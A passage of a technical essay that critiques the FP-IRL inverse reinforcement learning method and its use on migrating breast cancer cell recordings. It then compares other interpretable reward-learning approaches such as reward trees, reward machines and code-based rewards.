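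The rules could agree only if the mean of the next action were the same constant $c$ for every state and action. That requires

$$Q(s,a)=-\frac{(a-c)^2}{2\Delta t}+g(s)$$

With this $Q$, actions do not affect the state. Even then, the policy's variance is $\Delta t/\beta$, half of what the particle's step requires. No potential satisfies all the formulas exactly.

FP-IRL's "policy" is better understood as the long-run share of each action in each state. A cell with a high level of ERK will probably still have a high level a moment later, and this share doesn't capture that persistence. In the abstract of the October 2025 revision, Huang and colleagues still call the equivalence between the two frameworks conjectured and don't mention how the revised method models the next action.

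Another problem is that the reward formula leaves out the entropy bonus. Without that bonus, an optimal agent would always take its best action rather than follow the policy in step 4. For a soft-optimal agent, the formula overstates the reward by $\gamma/\beta$ times the entropy of the agent's next choice. In the two-patch foraging example, this would raise the reward for eating from 1 to 1.61 in the poor patch and from 2 to 2.14 in the rich patch, shrinking the difference between them by almost half.

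### A test built from the method's own formulas

For their synthetic test, Huang and colleagues chose a value function and used the formulas above to derive the dynamics, policy and reward from it. They calculated how a population would spread under that policy and dynamics, then gave FP-IRL the resulting densities. With 17 grid points on each axis, FP-IRL recovered the value function and reward accurately, and the error was larger on coarser grids.

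This shows that the fitting procedure works, but it can't test the conjecture, because the data were generated by assuming the conjecture is true. The densities were also exact, without the sampling noise that a limited number of real cells would add.

The simulated population chose each new action from the policy, while the fitted equation treats the action as part of the drifting particle. Both lead to the same density in the long run, so the mismatch should show up mainly before the population settles. Huang and colleagues found that their fitted model converged towards the right density over time, but the earlier transient behaviour was much harder to predict. They don't attribute this difficulty to the mismatch, and other errors in the fit could also cause it.

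### The cancer cells

The real data were the recordings of migrating breast cancer cells, which the chemical attractant drew to the left. FP-IRL assigned high reward to moving left at high speed, which agrees with the set-up. It also assigned high reward to a vertical component of velocity, which Huang and colleagues found interesting but didn't explain. Under the inferred policy, cells moving left fast had low Akt.

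The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Once behaviour has settled, the density is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, so

$$Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log p(s,a)+\text{constant}$$

If one combination of velocity and enzyme levels is twice as common as another, its value is higher by $0.69/\beta$. If velocity changes little between frames, the average reward at a given velocity is roughly $(1-\gamma)$ times the average value there, so it mostly reflects how common that velocity is. The attractant made the cells move left on average, which a histogram of their velocities would also have shown. The result about Akt would likewise follow from the Akt levels that fast, left-moving cells usually have. If the cells' behaviour had settled, neither finding requires the cells to have goals.

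The sample was also small for this kind of fit. It had 1,332 cells at each time step, while the finest synthetic grid has 83,521 nodes, or 63 nodes per cell. A grid with 5 points per axis has only 625 nodes, which gives about two cells per node, but grids this coarse were less accurate in the synthetic test.

Huang and colleagues use periodic boundaries, which join the two ends of each axis. After rescaling, the fastest leftward velocity is next to the fastest rightward one, so the model must assign both the same value. Leaving an empty margin around the data would reduce the effect. Someone who knows what the axes mean can spot this problem easily, which is an advantage of a readable model.

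A potential can't produce a sustained cycle, though this is less obvious from the formulas. A particle that always moves downhill can't return to its starting point without a random kick. *Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models* traces the recordings to a 2023 study by Ho and colleagues with "oscillatory ERK signaling" in its title. If the cells cycle out of step with one another, the population's density would not change, and FP-IRL, which fits only that density, would treat each cell's cycle as noise.

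The same article describes the actions as changes in Akt and ERK signalling, whereas the 2023 paper uses their levels. This affects what the inferred policy means, since "low Akt" and "falling Akt" are different behaviours. The two rules would still conflict if the actions were changes, because the particle's step would make each change depend on the previous one.

### The revision and the missing comparison

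The abstract of the 2025 revision no longer mentions the cancer cells. Huang and colleagues instead report accurate results on synthetic benchmarks and on a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out.

The ordinary version of this task breaks the method's assumption of a potential system, in which one variable's effect on the drift of another must equal the reverse effect. Raising the car's velocity by one unit raises the rate at which its position changes by one unit, so raising its position by one unit would have to raise its acceleration by one unit everywhere on the track. But that effect depends on the shape of the hill. The modification presumably matters a great deal, and success on a version adapted to the method wouldn't show that the method can handle the original.

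In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested FP-IRL against known answers but not against any neural method, and the abstract of the revised version doesn't mention such a comparison either. So far there is no evidence that FP-IRL recovers rewards more accurately than a deep network does from the same data.

### Grids and empty regions

A grid also limits how many variables a biologist can include. With 17 points per axis, ten dimensions require about 2 trillion nodes. Researchers have already combined up to seven fluorescent channels in one cell, and adding two components of velocity would require 119 billion nodes. A neural network can easily take nine inputs, but it would have just as few cells to learn from.

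The physics also doesn't solve the problem of generalisation, which Huang and colleagues had raised against models learned from observations alone. The fitted equation always multiplies the slope of the potential by the density. Where there are no cells, the density is zero, so the data don't constrain the potential. Terms that affect only those regions don't affect the fit, so the stepwise regression is likely to drop them. The value there would then default to zero.

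### Choosing what to read

FP-IRL assumes a law of motion, whereas *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) starts with what a researcher wants to know about a decision-maker, such as how aggressive a clinician is. It defines a planner that turns a short list of parameters into behaviour, and an inverse planner that finds the parameters whose behaviour is closest to what the clinician did. Running the inverse planner and then the planner gives the closest behaviour that the parameters can produce, which the paper calls a projection.

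The researcher fixes some parameters and learns the others. Jarrett and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since behaviour reveals nothing useful without assumptions. Their main example penalises an agent for departing from a default in how it decides, how it thinks the world works and how it updates its beliefs. The sizes of these penalties describe the agent's limitations. Most IRL methods would have to express every such peculiarity as part of the reward.

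They prefer models with a few discrete states, and point out that medical researchers often describe progressive dementia with only two to four. But the projection discards whatever the parameters can't express. Suppose an agent goes from A to B 80 per cent of the time and stays in B 60 per cent of the time. A researcher assumes that the door from A to B always opens and that the agent likes being in B, and learns one number for how consistently the agent acts on that preference. This model must predict the same percentage in both states. With equal data from each, the best fit is 70 per cent, which is too low for A and too high for B.

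The error is at least easy to detect. With 500 choices in each state, a model with two separate percentages makes the data about 30 billion times more probable than the readable model does. The comparison shows that the readable model is missing something, but not whether the agent distrusts the door out of B or leaves for some other reason.

### Trees, machines and code

Readable rewards can also take forms that people already use to write rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Bewley and Lécué (2022) that learns the reward as a binary tree from people's preferences. Each branching point tests a condition on the state and action, and each leaf gives a reward. The survey also describes a hybrid neural network in which a tree-like layer sorts the inputs into bins before a final layer calculates the reward.

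Trees suit rewards that jump at a threshold, but they represent gradual trade-offs poorly, such as the diagonal band in Yamaguchi and colleagues' map of worm values. A tree that tests one variable at a time has to approximate a diagonal with a staircase. If it cuts a square into strips, it needs 25 strips and about 50 leaves to put all but 1 per cent of the square on the correct side of the diagonal. Few people would recognise the diagonal from such a tree, even though each branch is easy to follow.

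A reward machine can represent goals that depend on past events. It has a few internal states and moves between them when certain events occur. For a mouse in a maze, one state could reward reaching the water and another, after a drink, could reward going home. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) use a logic solver to find a machine that explains an optimal agent's actions after different histories of events. They prove that the algorithm recovers the true machine or an equivalent one, provided that the observer knows the policy for long enough histories. They calculate the required length, which is finite, from the number of states in the environment and an upper limit on the number in the machine.

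This guarantee is unusually strong, but a biologist would have to choose the relevant events in advance and estimate the policy from limited data.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write candidate rewards as computer code, and an evolutionary search improves them against expert trajectories. The final reward is code that people can inspect and run, rather than a neural network. The tests covered simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions and tasks on Android phones. Sapora and colleagues report highly accurate rewards and strong policies compared with imitation learning and with reinforcement learning on the true reward.

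These results suggest that readable rewards needn't reduce performance much, even on robot benchmarks that usually require neural networks. But the tasks have familiar goals, so a language model can probably predict which quantities matter. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a cancer cell might be rewarded for. Readable code can also mislead, because a variable named "progress" may measure something else.

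A different compromise keeps the reward flexible and makes the statistical assumptions explicit. Older methods from economics restricted the reward to a simple form to get valid confidence intervals. Van der Laan and colleagues get them without that restriction, but they assume, among other things, that the policy and the dynamics don't change over time. The mice studied by Ashwood and colleagues would violate this assumption unless the state recorded the shift in their goal, which moved from water to the entrance within seconds. Whatever model produced the reward, a researcher can look for such changes by comparing early and late choices in the same state.

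### Are the assumptions easier to check?

FP-IRL's assumptions have consequences that a biologist could look for in recordings that already exist:

| Assumption | What the recordings should show |
|---|---|
| The next action depends only on the new state | Once the new velocity is known, the previous enzyme levels don't help to predict the new ones |
| The cells follow a potential | After behaviour settles, cells move from one region to another as often as they move back |
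| Random kicks are equally strong everywhere | After rescaling, unpredictable changes in velocity and enzyme levels have the same spread in every region |
| All cells share one policy | Knowing which cell it is doesn't improve predictions |

Some of these checks need little data. With 1,332 cells, chance correlations between previous and new enzyme levels would typically be about 0.03 in size, so two consecutive frames could reveal a real correlation of 0.1. The assumption that cells share a policy is already doubtful. *Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models*, which Huang and several colleagues co-wrote, proposes that cells behave differently because they perceive rewards differently.

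The network-based methods share some of these assumptions, which a researcher can check in the same way. BM-IRL, for example, also assumes that the next action depends only on the state. It doesn't assume a potential or equal noise everywhere, so it has fewer ways to be wrong about a cell's movements, but it can more easily fit them with the wrong combination of reward and dynamics. The physical model is easier to refute, and the oscillating ERK signals may well refute it for these cells.

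None of the four checks tests the link between the potential and value. Any value function has a matching reward, as Skalse and Abate also note, so the last step of FP-IRL will return a reward whether or not the conjecture holds. The article on cancer cells recommends testing inferred rewards with new genetic, chemical or environmental changes, and reversing the chemical gradient would be a simple one. Huang and colleagues' definition of the state includes a cell's velocity but not the direction of the gradient, so the inferred reward would still favour moving left when the attractant was on the right. Measuring velocity relative to the gradient would fix that, and the reversal would then test whether the same reward predicts how the cells turn round.
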